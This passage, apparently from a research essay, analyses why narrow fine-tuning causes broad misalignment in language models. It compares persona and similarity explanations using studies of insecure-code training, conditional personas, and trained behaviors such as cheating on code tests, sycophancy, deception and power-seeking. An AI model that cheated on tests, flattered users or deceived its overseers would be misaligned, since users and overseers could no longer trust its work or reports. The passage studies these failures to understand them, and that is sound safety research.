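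Distance from the training data also doesn't easily explain the result of the classroom control. The control's requests are also about code, so most test questions should be about equally far from both datasets, yet GPT-4o became misaligned after training on only one of them. Distance can help predict where a learned behavior will appear, but something else has to determine what the model learned.

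Li and colleagues added random tokens to questions, which could change the harmfulness score by 50 points or more. The change in distance barely predicted these shifts, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.06. A direction that they fitted specifically to predict harmfulness did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

The slopes that Mukherjee and colleagues measured also depended on which layers they trained, so the data and the original model don't fully determine spread. In OLMo-3-7B, the slope from medical advice to extreme sports was 1.15 when they trained the first three layers, 0.82 for all layers and 0.69 for the last three, although the distance between the training data and the test questions was the same each time.

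### Where the explanations fit together

The persona and similarity explanations are compatible if a model can learn a persona that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues suggest this in *Conditional misalignment*, using the term "conditional personas". Even when as little as 5% of the training data was insecure code, their models gave misaligned answers if a prompt asked for a Python string. These answers were worse than anything in the training data, which fits a persona better than copying. But they appeared only in contexts similar to the training data, which fits the similarity explanation.

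*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this idea. The researchers propose that a model has a default character that influences its behavior in every context, and more local characters for particular contexts. Training that changes the default character should therefore affect behavior widely, while the effects of training that changes a local character should stay within its context. They trained 120 models, each to show one of four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on code tests, under one of 15 system prompts. They call a behavior narrow if the model shows it much more often under the training prompt than under other prompts.

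The further the training prompt's activations were from the default character's, the narrower the behavior was, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. To test whether closeness makes behaviors spread, Zhao and colleagues first used unrelated web text to train a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. This cut the distance between the playful prompt and the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then taught the model new behaviors under the playful prompt, the behaviors spread much further. The gap between the training prompt and other prompts fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points for sycophancy, and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating.

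These experiments don't show that the default character is special, because it may lie near the middle of all the contexts the researchers tested. A behavior learned close to it would then be close to the other contexts too, which is the similarity explanation. Comparing each training prompt with each test prompt, rather than only with the default, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

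The model without safety training rules out lost safety training as the only cause. The evil-prompt comparison rules out a complete switch to one evil character, and the classroom control in GPT-4o rules out similarity to the training data alone. Weaker versions of all three explanations could still be true together. Fine-tuning might weaken the Assistant character in general, the data might determine which character replaces it, and similarity to the training data might determine when the new character appears.

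In that case, a shared cause could exist but be reachable only from nearby prompts. Let η be the level of the disposition and p a prompt. After training,

η(p) = η₀ + w(p) Δ

where η₀ is the level before training, Δ is the largest change that training makes, and w(p) falls from 1 near the training data to 0 far away. Suppose deception has a loading of 0.4, power-seeking 0.2, and Δ is 1. On prompts close to the training data, the two behaviors rise by 0.4 and 0.2. On distant prompts, where w is 0.1, they rise by 0.04 and 0.02. The ratio is 2 in both cases. But if a benchmark happens to test deception on distant prompts and power-seeking on close ones, it will record 0.04 and 0.2, and the common cause will seem to fail the proportionality test.

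Researchers could check this by measuring several behaviors on prompts at each distance from the training data and comparing the ratios between their shifts across distances. With a common cause, the shifts should shrink by the same proportion as the distance grows. If each behavior generalizes separately, some shifts should shrink faster than others. Li and colleagues gave each answer a single harmfulness score, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.
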